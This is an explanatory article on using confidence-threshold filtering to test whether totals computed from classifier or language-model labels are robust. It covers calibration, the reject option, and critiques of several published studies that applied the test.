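# Confidence-threshold filtering as a robustness test for classifiers

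## What a confidence score is and what it means to filter by it

Confidence-threshold filtering is a way to check a result computed from many machine predictions. A classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, labels a large body of material. An analyst then adds up the labels to get a result, such as that 60% of the comments are negative or that transport draws the most complaints. Most classifiers also give each label a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right. The analyst discards the labels with the lowest scores, recomputes the result, and repeats with a higher cut-off. If the result hardly changes, the analyst reports it as robust. The method appeals to analysts largely because it takes little work and requires no correct answers for comparison.

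### A single prediction

A classifier that sorts comments into negative, neutral and positive might be given the sentence "They finally fixed the bus shelter, a year late." If the classifier is a neural network, its last layer typically produces one raw score per class, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the three results, which is 9.18 in this example.

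| Class | Raw score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.66 |
| Neutral | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Positive | −0.4 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The label is the class with the largest probability, so this comment counts as negative. The confidence score is usually that same probability, 0.66. With three classes, it can never fall below one third. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) list other ways to produce a score, such as training several networks and pooling their outputs, or training one network to both predict and abstain. They still describe the top softmax probability as a popular method.

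Softmax guarantees that the numbers are positive and sum to one, but they may not match how often the classifier is right. Doubling the three raw scores leaves the label negative but raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.85, even though the sentence is the same. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes at 0.8 and on 60% of those it makes at 0.6. Checking this directly requires true labels.

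A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding mistakes. A classifier that gave every prediction a confidence of 0.6 and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its correct predictions from its wrong ones. Separating them depends on ranking quality, which is how well the scores place correct predictions above wrong ones, regardless of their actual values.

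An adversary could also tamper with the score. The doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes how an adversary could manipulate a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny people a service while the model's accuracy stays high.

### From one prediction to a total

An aggregate output is any quantity an analyst computes from many predictions, such as a class share, a ranking of topics, an average or a regression coefficient. The threshold, written θ, is the lowest confidence at which the analyst keeps a prediction. Coverage is the fraction of predictions that remain at a given θ.

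Suppose the classifier labels ten comments, including the one about the bus shelter. It labels six negative, with confidence scores of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.84, 0.66 and 0.45. It labels two positive, at 0.91 and 0.71, and two neutral, at 0.76 and 0.58. The aggregate output is the share of comments in each class.

| Threshold θ | Predictions kept | Coverage | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
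| 0 | 10 | 100% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 80% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Each row shows the share of each class at one confidence threshold θ. The share of class s is the fraction of predictions with confidence of at least θ that have label s. The filtering test compares the shares in each row with those in the first row.

Whether the result is robust to filtering depends on which claim the analyst is testing. Negative is the largest class in every row, so the analyst can still say that most comments are negative, but not that 60% of them are, because that share rises to 80% once half the comments are removed. By then, no neutral comments remain. These changes don't show which of the ten labels were right.

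### The reject option

Engineers set confidence cut-offs to keep individual mistakes out of a system long before anyone used them to test totals. The model withholds its answer on cases where its confidence is too low. This practice is now called selective prediction, and its older name is the reject option.

Filtering by confidence goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), Chow let the machine reject a mark instead of identifying it as a particular character. A correct reading carried the lowest penalty, a rejection a higher one, and a misreading the highest. The best machine calculates the expected penalty for each possible decision and chooses the decision with the lowest.

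When all misreadings carry the same penalty, this policy amounts to setting a threshold on the probability of the most likely character. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a misreading, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading. Accepting a character that has probability p of being right then carries an average penalty of 10 × (1 − p), which is less than the penalty for rejecting it only if p exceeds 0.9. The threshold rises if the penalty for rejection is lower and falls if the penalty for misreading is lower. Chow also proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors.

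The proof assumes that the machine knows the true probabilities, and Chow conceded that realistic estimates of the noise are hard to get. Under the same assumption, Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows that the optimum system's error rate can be calculated from how its rejection rate changes with the threshold. A formula in Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) shows why. It covers the case of two classes, where the machine rejects whenever the larger class probability, w, falls below a threshold set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection. A case accepted at probability w has a 1 − w chance of being wrong, so adding up 1 − w over the accepted cases gives the expected number of errors without using any true labels.

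For the ten comments, the sum gives about 2.3 expected mistakes in the full set and about 0.5 among the five with confidence above 0.8. This calculation needs no labels, but it is only as reliable as the calibration of the scores.

Neural network researchers adopted the threshold without the theory behind it. In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applied a cut-off to the strongest output of a network that read handwritten characters, and sent the rejected characters to a human transcriber. They compared this method with a second neural network, trained on all the outputs of the first to decide which readings to accept. They expected the second network to be more accurate, but their tests did not show this. They explained that the first network had already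 removed most of the information about accuracy from every output except the strongest. They also noted that some rejected readings are correct, and that each of these adds to the typing the machine was supposed to save.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought the method to modern image classifiers in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They called the largest softmax probability the "softmax response" and described a selective classifier as a pair of functions: one predicts a class, and the other returns 1 if the confidence is at least θ and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average value of the second function, and selective risk is the error rate among the predictions it lets through. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, and an algorithm uses a set of labelled images to find a threshold that meets it with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs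 in ten classes, they started from a network with about 93.5% accuracy and could guarantee a 1% error rate while answering on more than 78% of the images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv knew of no rigorous explanation for why the softmax response works. They needed its values only to rank the cases sensibly, not to be true probabilities, because their guarantee about errors came from labelled images. Chow relied on known probabilities instead. A threshold set without either labelled data or known probabilities guarantees nothing about errors.

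### The same cut-off without labels

Selective prediction withholds a classifier's low-confidence answers so that the remaining answers can be used, and it sends the withheld cases to a person or some other fallback. In the filtering test, nobody looks at the discarded cases again. The analyst typically still reports the total for the full set and uses the filtered totals only for comparison.

Confidence-threshold filtering appeals to people who study large collections of text because it needs no true labels. A sociologist who runs a ready-made sentiment model over a hundred thousand comments has none, and getting them means paying several people to read a sample and settle their disagreements. The confidence scores come with the predictions, and recomputing a percentage at five thresholds takes seconds. Stracqualursi and Agati (2026) used the test on unlabelled Reddit discussions in *Statistical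 Measures for Explainable Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, and they recommend label-free checks of this kind before a team spends money on annotation.

Filtering by confidence is a sensible quick first check, but it is risky to treat the result as a substitute for true labels. If a model mistakes sarcasm for praise with a confidence of 0.95, those mistakes will remain at every threshold up to 0.95, and the total can still look steady.

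### Three questions called robustness

Much of the confusion about the test arises because researchers use the word "robust" in at least three senses. They may mean that the total would not change if the uncertain cases were removed, if different cases were sampled, or if someone altered the inputs. Filtering tests only the first. It changes which predictions the analyst counts and leaves the inputs and the predictions themselves unchanged.

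Researchers often drop difficult cases and repeat an analysis, with or without confidence scores. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), a study of how language models respond to persuasion, repeated its analysis without the two topics on which the models' initial answers varied most, the keto diet and ice baths. Across twelve combinations of model and topic category, the estimated effects changed by 0.044 on average and by at most 0.186, and none changed sign, so the main findings did not depend on those two topics. This check filtered whole topics by variability rather than single predictions by confidence, but it likewise tested whether the results depended on the least settled cases.

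Sampling uncertainty is a separate matter, usually measured with the bootstrap. From N observed cases, the analyst draws N at random with replacement, computes the total, and repeats this about a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results shows how much the total might have differed with another sample. For the ten comments, that range is 30% to 90% negative. With ten thousand comments in the same proportions, it would narrow to about one percentage point either side of 60%, but filtering at 0.8 would still raise the negative share to 80%. More data therefore reduces sampling uncertainty without making the total less sensitive to filtering. Stracqualursi and Agati run the bootstrap alongside the filtering test as a measure of a different kind of stability.

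Confidence filtering leaves the inputs unchanged, so it does not directly test perturbation robustness, which is very often what "robustness" means in machine learning: the stability of a model's predictions when someone rewords a sentence or adds faint noise to an image. High confidence is weak evidence of this stability. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) compares two ways of marking predictions as robust. One accepts a prediction when its calibrated probability is high enough, and the other when it conforms to an explanation built from concepts that a program can check. The two had about equally good trade-offs between how many predictions they accepted and how accurate those predictions were. But when the researchers altered the inputs, the change needed to get past the probability check was almost ten times smaller than the change needed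 to get past the explanation check. Predictions can therefore pass a strict confidence threshold and be mostly correct, yet still change after small edits to the inputs.

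## How published studies have run the filtering test

An analyst who has saved a classifier's output can run the filtering test in a few minutes. The steps are the same for a percentage, a ranking or a regression coefficient:

1. Run the classifier once on the whole collection, and save a label and a confidence score for every prediction. Save all the class probabilities too if the aggregate output uses them.
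2. Compute the aggregate output from all the predictions. This is the baseline.
3. Choose a rising series of thresholds, and decide how large a change would count against the result.
4. At each threshold θ, discard every prediction with confidence below θ, and recompute the aggregate output from the rest with the same formula.
5. Record the coverage at each threshold, both for the whole set and for each class or topic.
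6. Compare each new value with the baseline. Check whether its sign or rank order differs, and whether its size differs by more than the amount chosen in step 3.

Each of the three studies below leaves out at least one of these steps, which limits what its check could have found.

### Sentiment towards topics on Reddit

Stracqualursi and Agati used the most thresholds of the three. In February 2025 they collected 978 posts and 11,547 comments from three Reddit communities about the environment, climate change and renewable energy. They applied a ready-made model from PyABSA, an open-source library, without training it on Reddit text. The model picks out the topics that a sentence mentions, such as "oil" or "solar", and gives each mention a probability of being positive, negative or neutral. It labelled 48.6% of the mentions in posts and 67.6% of those in comments as negative.

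For the test, they averaged the probabilities instead of counting the labels. Suppose topic A has N mentions, and pᵢ(s) is the probability that the model gives to sentiment s in mention i. The mean profile of the topic is the average probability of each sentiment:

w(A, s) = (1/N) × Σᵢ pᵢ(s)

Two numbers summarise this profile. Entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the three sentiments, and dominance is the largest of the three averages:

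H(A) = −Σₛ w(A, s) × ln w(A, s)

D(A) = maxₛ w(A, s)

Entropy is 0 when one sentiment has all the probability, and reaches its maximum of ln 3, about 1.10, when the three sentiments are equally likely. Dominance ranges from one third to 1.

Stracqualursi and Agati illustrate the formulas with three sentences that mention a battery. The last row of this table extends their example by applying a threshold of 0.8, which removes the third sentence.

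| Mention of "battery" | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean profile, all three | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.23 | |
| Mean profile at θ = 0.8 | 0.495 | 0.465 | 0.04 | |

Filtering lowers the entropy from 1.07 to 0.83 and raises the dominance from 0.40 to 0.495. The topic looks clearer by both measures, although the two remaining sentences contradict each other.

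The entropy of a mean profile is high either because the model is uncertain about single mentions or because its confident predictions disagree. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, avoid mixing the two by calculating entropy for each news article before averaging. For the three battery sentences, the separate entropies average 0.59, well below the mean profile's 1.07, because the predictions differ between sentences.

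Stracqualursi and Agati separate the two causes by comparing dominance with a topic's average confidence, which can never be lower than its dominance. In the comments, "china" had an average confidence of 0.90 but a dominance of only 0.43. They interpret this combination as a sign of a polarising topic, where the model's predictions have high confidence but conflict with each other. For "prices", both figures were 0.97, which they interpret as consensus.

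The researchers set the confidence threshold θ at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They predicted that as θ increased, entropy would fall, dominance would rise, and the ranking of the most prominent topics would shift. With three classes, the largest probability is always at least one third, so thresholds of 0 and 0.2 discard nothing, and the test compared the full set with three filtered sets.

The first two predictions held for both posts and comments. Mean entropy fell and mean dominance rose at each step, along nearly parallel lines for the two sources. Discarding low-confidence predictions tends to produce both changes whether or not the labels are right, so the changes are weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Each mean also includes only topics that still have at least one mention, so the mean at a threshold of 0.8 covers fewer topics than the mean at 0. The researchers also planned to compare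 the topic rankings across thresholds, but did not report that comparison in their results.

Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the number of distinct topics fell from 330 to 296 in the posts and from 1,261 to 1,137 in the comments, a loss of about 10% in each. Stracqualursi and Agati took this small loss as a sign that the model's "expressive capacity remains largely intact". But a topic is counted as long as one mention of it remains, so the counts might have looked much the same even if filtering had removed half the predictions. The paper does not report how many predictions remained at each threshold, so readers cannot calculate the coverage.

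Nor can readers work out how filtering affected a particular topic. The paper gives three different sets of values for "trump" in the comments:

| Where the values appear | Dominance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| List of the most frequent topics | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Comparison of posts with comments | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Bootstrap results at θ = 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Filtering cut the topic's dominance by 0.23 if the baseline is the list of frequent topics, but changed it very little if the baseline is the table comparing posts with comments. For "solar" in the posts, the leading sentiment is positive in the list but negative in the comparison. The list has "prices" and "temperatures" where the other two tables have "price" and "temperature", so the authors may have merged different forms of a word for some tables and not for others, which would change which mentions belong to a topic.

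Some of the discrepancies must be mistakes. The comparison table gives "oil" in the posts a dominance of 0.99 and an entropy of 0.52, but a profile with 0.99 on one sentiment has an entropy of at most about 0.06. According to a note under the table, its entropies are on the scale that runs to 1.10, but the values for "china" in the posts are possible only on a scale from 0 to 1.

After filtering at 0.8, Stracqualursi and Agati bootstrapped the ten most frequent topics in each source, with 1,000 resamples per topic. The width of the 95% intervals for dominance depended heavily on the number of mentions. In the comments, "trump" had 388 mentions and an interval of 0.49 to 0.57, while "price" had 66 mentions and an interval of 0.89 to 0.99. In the posts, "plastic" had 6 mentions and an interval of 0.50 to 1.00. Because the bootstrap covered only the filtered set, it cannot show whether filtering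 made the estimates more or less stable.

The check could still have shown whether a topic looks divided only because the model is uncertain. Every prediction kept at the 0.8 threshold gives one sentiment a probability of at least 0.8. If all the remaining predictions about "trump" favoured the same sentiment, the topic's dominance would be at least 0.8. It was 0.53, so many high-confidence predictions must favour different sentiments. The conflict between the tables does not affect this conclusion, which uses only the filtered values. The result does not establish whether Reddit users disagree about the topic or the model misclassifies neutral remarks as criticism with high confidence.

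### The aims of education grants

*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a confidence threshold to decide which labels needed review. The study covered 8,715 education grants from the US National Science Foundation. GPT-4, a large language model, classified each proposal as theoretical, practical or balanced, where a balanced proposal had to link theory and practice explicitly. The model could also answer "unclear", and it gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1.

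Of the 8,642 proposals with enough text to classify, 7,681 received a label with confidence of at least 0.80. Of the other 961, 567 received a label with lower confidence and 394 were marked "unclear". GPT-4 classified these 961 again with a stricter prompt, which settled 681 of them. Two trained people reviewed the remaining 280, and a third settled disagreements. They dropped 28 proposals that had too little detail, leaving 8,614 labels in the final set.

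One study tested its threshold by raising it to 0.85. This cut the number of automatically accepted labels from 7,681 to 6,914 but changed the final shares of the three categories by at most half a percentage point, so the study concluded that the distribution was stable.

Those shares include the reviewed cases, so they do not show the effect of removing uncertain predictions. The published counts are enough to run the ordinary filtering test at 0.80. Subtracting the reviewed cases from the final totals leaves 2,184 theoretical, 3,746 practical and 1,751 balanced labels.

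| Set of labels | Number | Theoretical | Practical | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, without "unclear" | 8,248 | 26.5% | 45.4% | 28.1% |
| Only those with confidence of at least 0.80 | 7,681 | 28.4% | 48.8% | 22.8% |
| After review, threshold 0.80 | 8,614 | 27.8% | 48.0% | 24.1% |
| After review, threshold 0.85 | not given | 28.2% | 47.5% | 24.3% |

Filtering alone lowers the balanced share from 28.1% to 22.8%, a drop about ten times the largest change that Gao and colleagues report. The theoretical and practical counts are the same among the confident labels as among all the first answers, so all 567 low-confidence labels must have been "balanced". Such a clean split is surprising, and an error in the published tables could also explain it. Still, the balanced category is the hardest of the three to recognise, because it depends on a link between theory and practice that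 an abstract may only imply.

The study's own check raised the threshold to 0.85, which sent another 767 labels to review. If review had often changed those labels in the same direction, the final shares would have moved, by up to about nine percentage points. They changed little, which suggests that review kept most of the labels with confidence between 0.80 and 0.85, or that its corrections cancelled out. However, in the main run GPT-4 itself settled most of the cases under review. If the same happened at 0.85, a mistake that the model makes consistently could have passed through both rounds.

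Gao and colleagues also had reviewers inspect 150 high-confidence labels, and the reviewers accepted 139 (92.7%). Unlike the stable shares, the acceptance rate is direct evidence about whether the confident labels are right.

The study's main findings come from regressions that compare how scholars' publications and citations changed after theoretical, practical and balanced grants. The threshold check covers only the shares of the three categories. Those shares can stay nearly the same even when the proposals in each category change, so the check cannot show whether the regression results would hold at a threshold of 0.85.

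### Google's AI summaries and activity on Reddit

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, re-estimated a regression after filtering. They asked whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, draw readers away from Reddit or send more people to it. Google does not let the summaries cite Reddit communities with adult content, so the authors compared how activity changed in ordinary and adult communities after Google extended the feature to six more countries on August 15, 2024. Ordinary communities gained 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0%, relative to adult ones.

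In one study, researchers expected a larger gain in communities where people go for opinions and experiences, which a summary cannot easily replace. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's language models, classify each community from its name, title and description. They told the model to label a community fact-based if a visitor could get most of its value by reading posts alone, and experience-based otherwise. It labelled 59,450 communities fact-based and 45,525 experience-based, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each.

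The label then entered a regression with daily activity as the outcome:

activity = β₁ × (ordinary × after) + β₂ × (experience × after) + β₃ × (ordinary × after × experience) + community effects + day effects + error

Each word in brackets equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. β₁ is the effect of the summaries on fact-based communities, and β₃ is the extra effect on experience-based ones. The community and day effects account for lasting differences between communities and for shifts that affect all of Reddit on a given day.

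For the filtering test, Zhang and colleagues kept only the 85,332 communities (81.3%) that Gemini had labelled with confidence of at least 0.8, then estimated the same regression again.

| Estimate | All labelled communities | Confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments a day: effect on fact-based communities | 7.68 | 9.45 |
| Comments a day: extra effect on experience-based ones | 9.87 (standard error 2.55) | 9.57 (standard error 3.05) |
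| Comments a day: ratio of experience-based to fact-based effect | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Commenters a day: effect on fact-based communities | 3.54 | 4.49 |
| Commenters a day: extra effect on experience-based ones | 6.40 (standard error 0.99) | 6.15 (standard error 1.20) |
| Commenters a day: ratio of experience-based to fact-based effect | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Filtering changed the extra effect on experience-based communities by 3% for comments and 4% for commenters, far less than its standard error, and the effect stayed statistically significant. This supports the authors' claim that borderline labels do not drive the difference between the two kinds of community. The ratios changed more. The paper's introduction reports effects 2.3 and 2.8 times as large in experience-based communities as in fact-based ones. After filtering, these ratios fall to 2.0 and 2.4, mainly because the estimated effect on fact-based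 communities rose by about a quarter.

That rise could have occurred even if every discarded label was correct. Gemini was instructed to give a low score when a community's name and description were uninformative, so the filter removed vaguely described communities as well as those of a mixed kind. In the same study, the largest quarter of communities gained about 35 comments a day and the smallest quarter less than one. If the vaguely described communities tend to be small, removing them would raise the average effect.

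Wrong labels can shrink the gap that a regression measures between two groups, which helps to show what this check could have detected. When some members of each group belong in the other, the two group averages move towards each other. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) applies this result, which Aigner published in 1973, to labels made by language models. If 10% of each group belongs in the other, a true gap of 10 comments shrinks to 8. Labelling ten times as many records does not restore the gap, because the share of wrong labels stays the same.

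If Gemini's low-confidence labels had been much worse than the rest, discarding them should have widened the gap between experience-based and fact-based communities. If Gemini had guessed at random for all the discarded communities and labelled the others correctly, and the two sets were otherwise alike, the extra effect on comments would have risen from 9.87 to about 12.1. It fell slightly instead, which gives no sign that the low-confidence labels were much worse. But a rise of that size would have been smaller than the standard error of the filtered estimate, so even random guessing on almost a fifth of the communities would have been hard to tell from chance variation. Filtering also would not have removed labels that Gemini got wrong with high confidence.

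Zhang and colleagues used a single cut-off, so their test cannot show whether the estimate drifts as θ rises. *A Microarray Platform-Independent Classification Tool for Cell of Origin Class* (2013) tested several cut-offs on a classifier that uses gene activity to sort lymphomas, which are cancers of the immune system, into subtypes. The researchers raised the confidence threshold from 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and compared how long patients with the two main subtypes survived. The difference in survival generally grew, which suggests that the scores carried medical information, since survival was measured independently of the classifier. In some data sets, however, the difference was larger at 0.7 than at 0.8. The researchers thought this might be because few patients remained at the highest thresholds. A hard threshold also left more tumours unclassified, so they did not use one in the final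 tool.

### Changing the classifier or the prompt

The Reddit sentiment study, the grant study and the study of AI summaries each tested labels from one model. A result can hold at every threshold and still depend on that model. *Using automated text classification to explore uncertainty in NICE appraisals for drugs* provides an example, although its threshold worked differently. The researchers trained a classifier to find paragraphs that discuss uncertainty in reports from NICE, which assesses whether England's health service should pay for new drugs. They counted a paragraph if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.5, so moving the threshold changes some paragraphs' labels but discards none of them.

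In one study, the regression results were robust to different cut-offs, but the estimates differed between classifiers. With the main classifier, the odds ratio linking paragraphs about uncertainty to appraisals of drugs for very rare diseases was 1.44, a statistically significant positive association. With a second classifier it was 1.38, which was not significant. With a third it was 0.82, a negative association that was also not significant. The estimated share of all paragraphs that were about uncertainty was 39%, 43% or 58%, depending on the classifier.

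With language models, the wording and layout of the prompt also matter. In Gao and colleagues' first trial while developing their prompt, the model wrongly labelled 15.8% of the proposals "balanced". After they rewrote the instructions to require an explicit link between theory and practice, the figure in a new sample was 6.9%. Their threshold test used only the finished prompt, so it could not show how much the shares would change under another reasonable wording.

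In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models' labels depend on task design. They had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under twelve designs, which varied whether the model judged both categories together, saw the tweets singly or in groups of six, and had to state its confidence. The definitions stayed the same. Across combinations of model and design, the estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. When a model repeated the same task, the median agreement between its labels was 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. When only the task design changed, the median fell to 0.76.

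The models' stated confidence matched how often a model agreed with its own labels from another run or task design more closely than how often it agreed with people. The average gap between confidence and agreement was at most 0.10 for the model's own labels, but 0.16 to 0.22 for an individual human annotator's labels. Reiter and colleagues conclude that filtering out low-confidence labels cannot replace comparing task designs.

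Asking for a confidence score also raised the share of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Gao et al. and Zhang et al. both requested the score in the same prompt as the label, so their baselines may include a similar effect. Showing the tweets in groups of six lowered the average confidence for offensive language by 6.6 percentage points, so a fixed threshold of 0.8 could keep different tweets depending only on how the researcher presented them.

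## Choosing the confidence score and the thresholds

The confidence score and the thresholds together determine which predictions a filtering test removes, so an analyst has to choose both before running it. The same prediction can be above 0.8 on one score and below 0.8 on another, so a result that holds "at a threshold of 0.8" is hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

### Scores from the class probabilities

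When a classifier returns a probability for every class, three confidence scores can be calculated directly from those probabilities. The top probability is the usual choice. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. Entropy, which the Reddit sentiment study applied to whole topics, also works for a single prediction. Filtering by entropy means discarding the predictions with the highest values.

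The three scores can disagree about which prediction is the least certain:

| Comment | Class probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.48, 0.40, 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.03 |

Filtering by top probability removes B first, filtering by margin removes A first, and filtering by entropy removes C first. With only two classes, all three filters remove examples in the same order, because the second probability is always one minus the first.

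If the probabilities are correct, the top probability is the best of the three scores for finding mistakes because it equals the chance that the label is right, which is why Chow's rule uses it. The margin and the entropy can do better only when the probabilities are distorted, as they often are in practice. None of the three detects a confident mistake. If a three-class model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.95, the margin is at least 0.90 and the entropy is at most 0.23, so all three scores indicate high confidence.

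### Agreement between models

An ensemble runs several models on each item and uses their agreement as the score. The usual method is to average the class probabilities and take the largest average. Suppose five models sort a comment into positive or negative. Three give negative a probability of 0.9, and two give positive a probability of 0.9. Each model has a confidence of 0.9, but the ensemble's score is only 0.58, the average probability for negative.

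An ensemble requires training and running several models instead of one. It also misses any mistake that all its members make, and models trained on the same data tend to share mistakes. Counting votes gives a coarser confidence score than averaging probabilities, because five models voting on two classes can produce only three levels of agreement (three, four or five votes for the winner).

### Scores from a language model

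A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in its answer. If each label is a single token, an analyst can use these probabilities like those of an ordinary classifier. The analyst can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words such as "high" and "low".

In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) compared five confidence scores on three tasks from computational social science: classifying the stance of tweets, the ideology of passages from political books, and the framing of news about gun violence. They ranked each model's labels from least to most confident, then measured how quickly a person checking the labels in that order would find the wrong ones. A random order scores about 50, and higher is better. This table averages their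 results over the three tasks.

| Score | GPT-4o | Flan-UL2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in words | 60.2 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Stated confidence, as a number | 63.3 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Probability of the top token | 55.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 |
| Gap between the top two log probabilities | 65.9 | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| Ensemble of the three models | 67.7 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

The ensemble score adds up the log-probability gaps of all the models that chose the same label. For stance labels from Flan-UL2, checking the 20% with the lowest ensemble scores would have found about half of all the mistakes. But on political ideology, the ensemble score did worse than the simple log-probability gap for both Flan-UL2 and Llama.

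The top token's probability did surprisingly badly for GPT-4o. On political ideology it scored 42.4, worse than a random order. Farr and colleagues observed that GPT-4o often gave its chosen label a modest probability even in easy cases. A likely reason is that some of the probability went to other ways of starting the answer. The gap between two log probabilities is the logarithm of their ratio, so a loss that reduces both labels' probabilities by the same factor cancels out.

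These models are now old, and token probabilities have become harder to get. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models through commercial services in September 2026, and none of the services returned usable token probabilities. An analyst who wants them generally has to run an open model locally. Otherwise, the main option is stated confidence.

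Asking a model to state its confidence takes one extra line in the prompt. Across 48 combinations of model and task, adding that line changed accuracy by a median of 0.2 percentage points, though by 11.4 points in one combination. The stated scores can also be unusable. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number for 55% of the items, apparently to decline to estimate. Applying a threshold to those numbers would discard more than half the labels for a reason unrelated to how hard the items were.

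### Ranking and calibration

How the model ranks cases by confidence determines which ones the filter removes first, and therefore the total when 80% of the predictions remain. Calibration affects how to interpret a score threshold, because a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct only if the model is calibrated.

Analysts often recalibrate scores before using them, by fitting a function that maps the raw score to the observed accuracy on labelled examples. Rabanser and Papernot explain why this does little for selective prediction. If the function is strictly increasing, predictions keep the same ranking, so the most confident 80% are the same predictions as before. A filtering test therefore gives the same class shares at 80% coverage, although the threshold that produces this coverage changes.

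This holds only if the function is strictly increasing. Histogram binning, a common recalibration method, creates ties because it gives every prediction within a range of scores the same new value. An analyst who must discard half of a tied group can then only choose at random.

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. It never changes the label, and with two classes it never changes the ranking. With three or more classes it occasionally does. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two inputs:

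| Input | Raw scores | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Input 1 has two equally weak competing classes, and input 2 has one strong competing class and one very weak one. A higher temperature raises the probabilities of weak classes most, proportionally, so confidence falls more for input 1. Such a swap in ranking is rare because it needs a particular pattern of raw scores. Using the gap between the top two log probabilities avoids it, because that gap equals the difference between the two raw scores divided by T, and changing T rescales every gap by the same factor.

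In experiments with three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made the probabilities better calibrated but left the distance to a perfect ranking about the same. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging can move individual predictions up or down the ranking. The pattern was the same when Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, answered multiple-choice questions.

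Recalibration matters when the aggregate output uses the probabilities themselves. A mean profile averages them, so a temperature above 1 flattens the profile and raises its entropy even if the analyst discards nothing. An analyst who plans to recalibrate should do so before computing the baseline.

Recalibrating confidence scores can drastically change how many labels a fixed threshold removes. Ibrahim and Zaki fitted a temperature to each language model's stated confidence, using labelled items from three pilot tasks. They measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. For Llama 4 Scout, the median error on the other tasks fell from 0.312 to 0.060. The fitted temperature was 8.4, which turns a stated confidence of 0.9 into about 0.57 and 0.99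 into about 0.63. A threshold of 0.9 would then remove almost every label, although the correction doesn't change how the labels rank by confidence.

### How confidence performs on different tasks

Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the most extensive recent test of confidence in text annotation. They used 18 tasks, such as judging whether a headline is misinformation or a request is polite, with 7,977 labelled items in total. Three tasks served as a pilot, and the main results come from the other 15. Besides the 19 language models, they tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" released that September. Jev takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a choice, a probability for each answer and a confidence score. It cannot write free text.

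On the median task, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 37.6% of the items, and the median accuracy of those labels was 0.815. The tasks varied widely around that figure:

| Task | Accuracy of Jev's labels at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.975 |
| Features of Indian English | 0.922 |
| Change in a word's meaning | 0.909 |
| Which speaker has more power | 0.644 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 0.611 |
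| Empathy in peer support | 0.383 |

On the empathy task, the model's confidence barely predicted whether its labels were right. The model had to decide whether a reply in a peer-support conversation explored the other person's experience strongly, weakly or not at all. It labeled 78% of the replies with a confidence of 0.9 or above, and 38.3% of those labels were right, compared with 37.1% for the full set.

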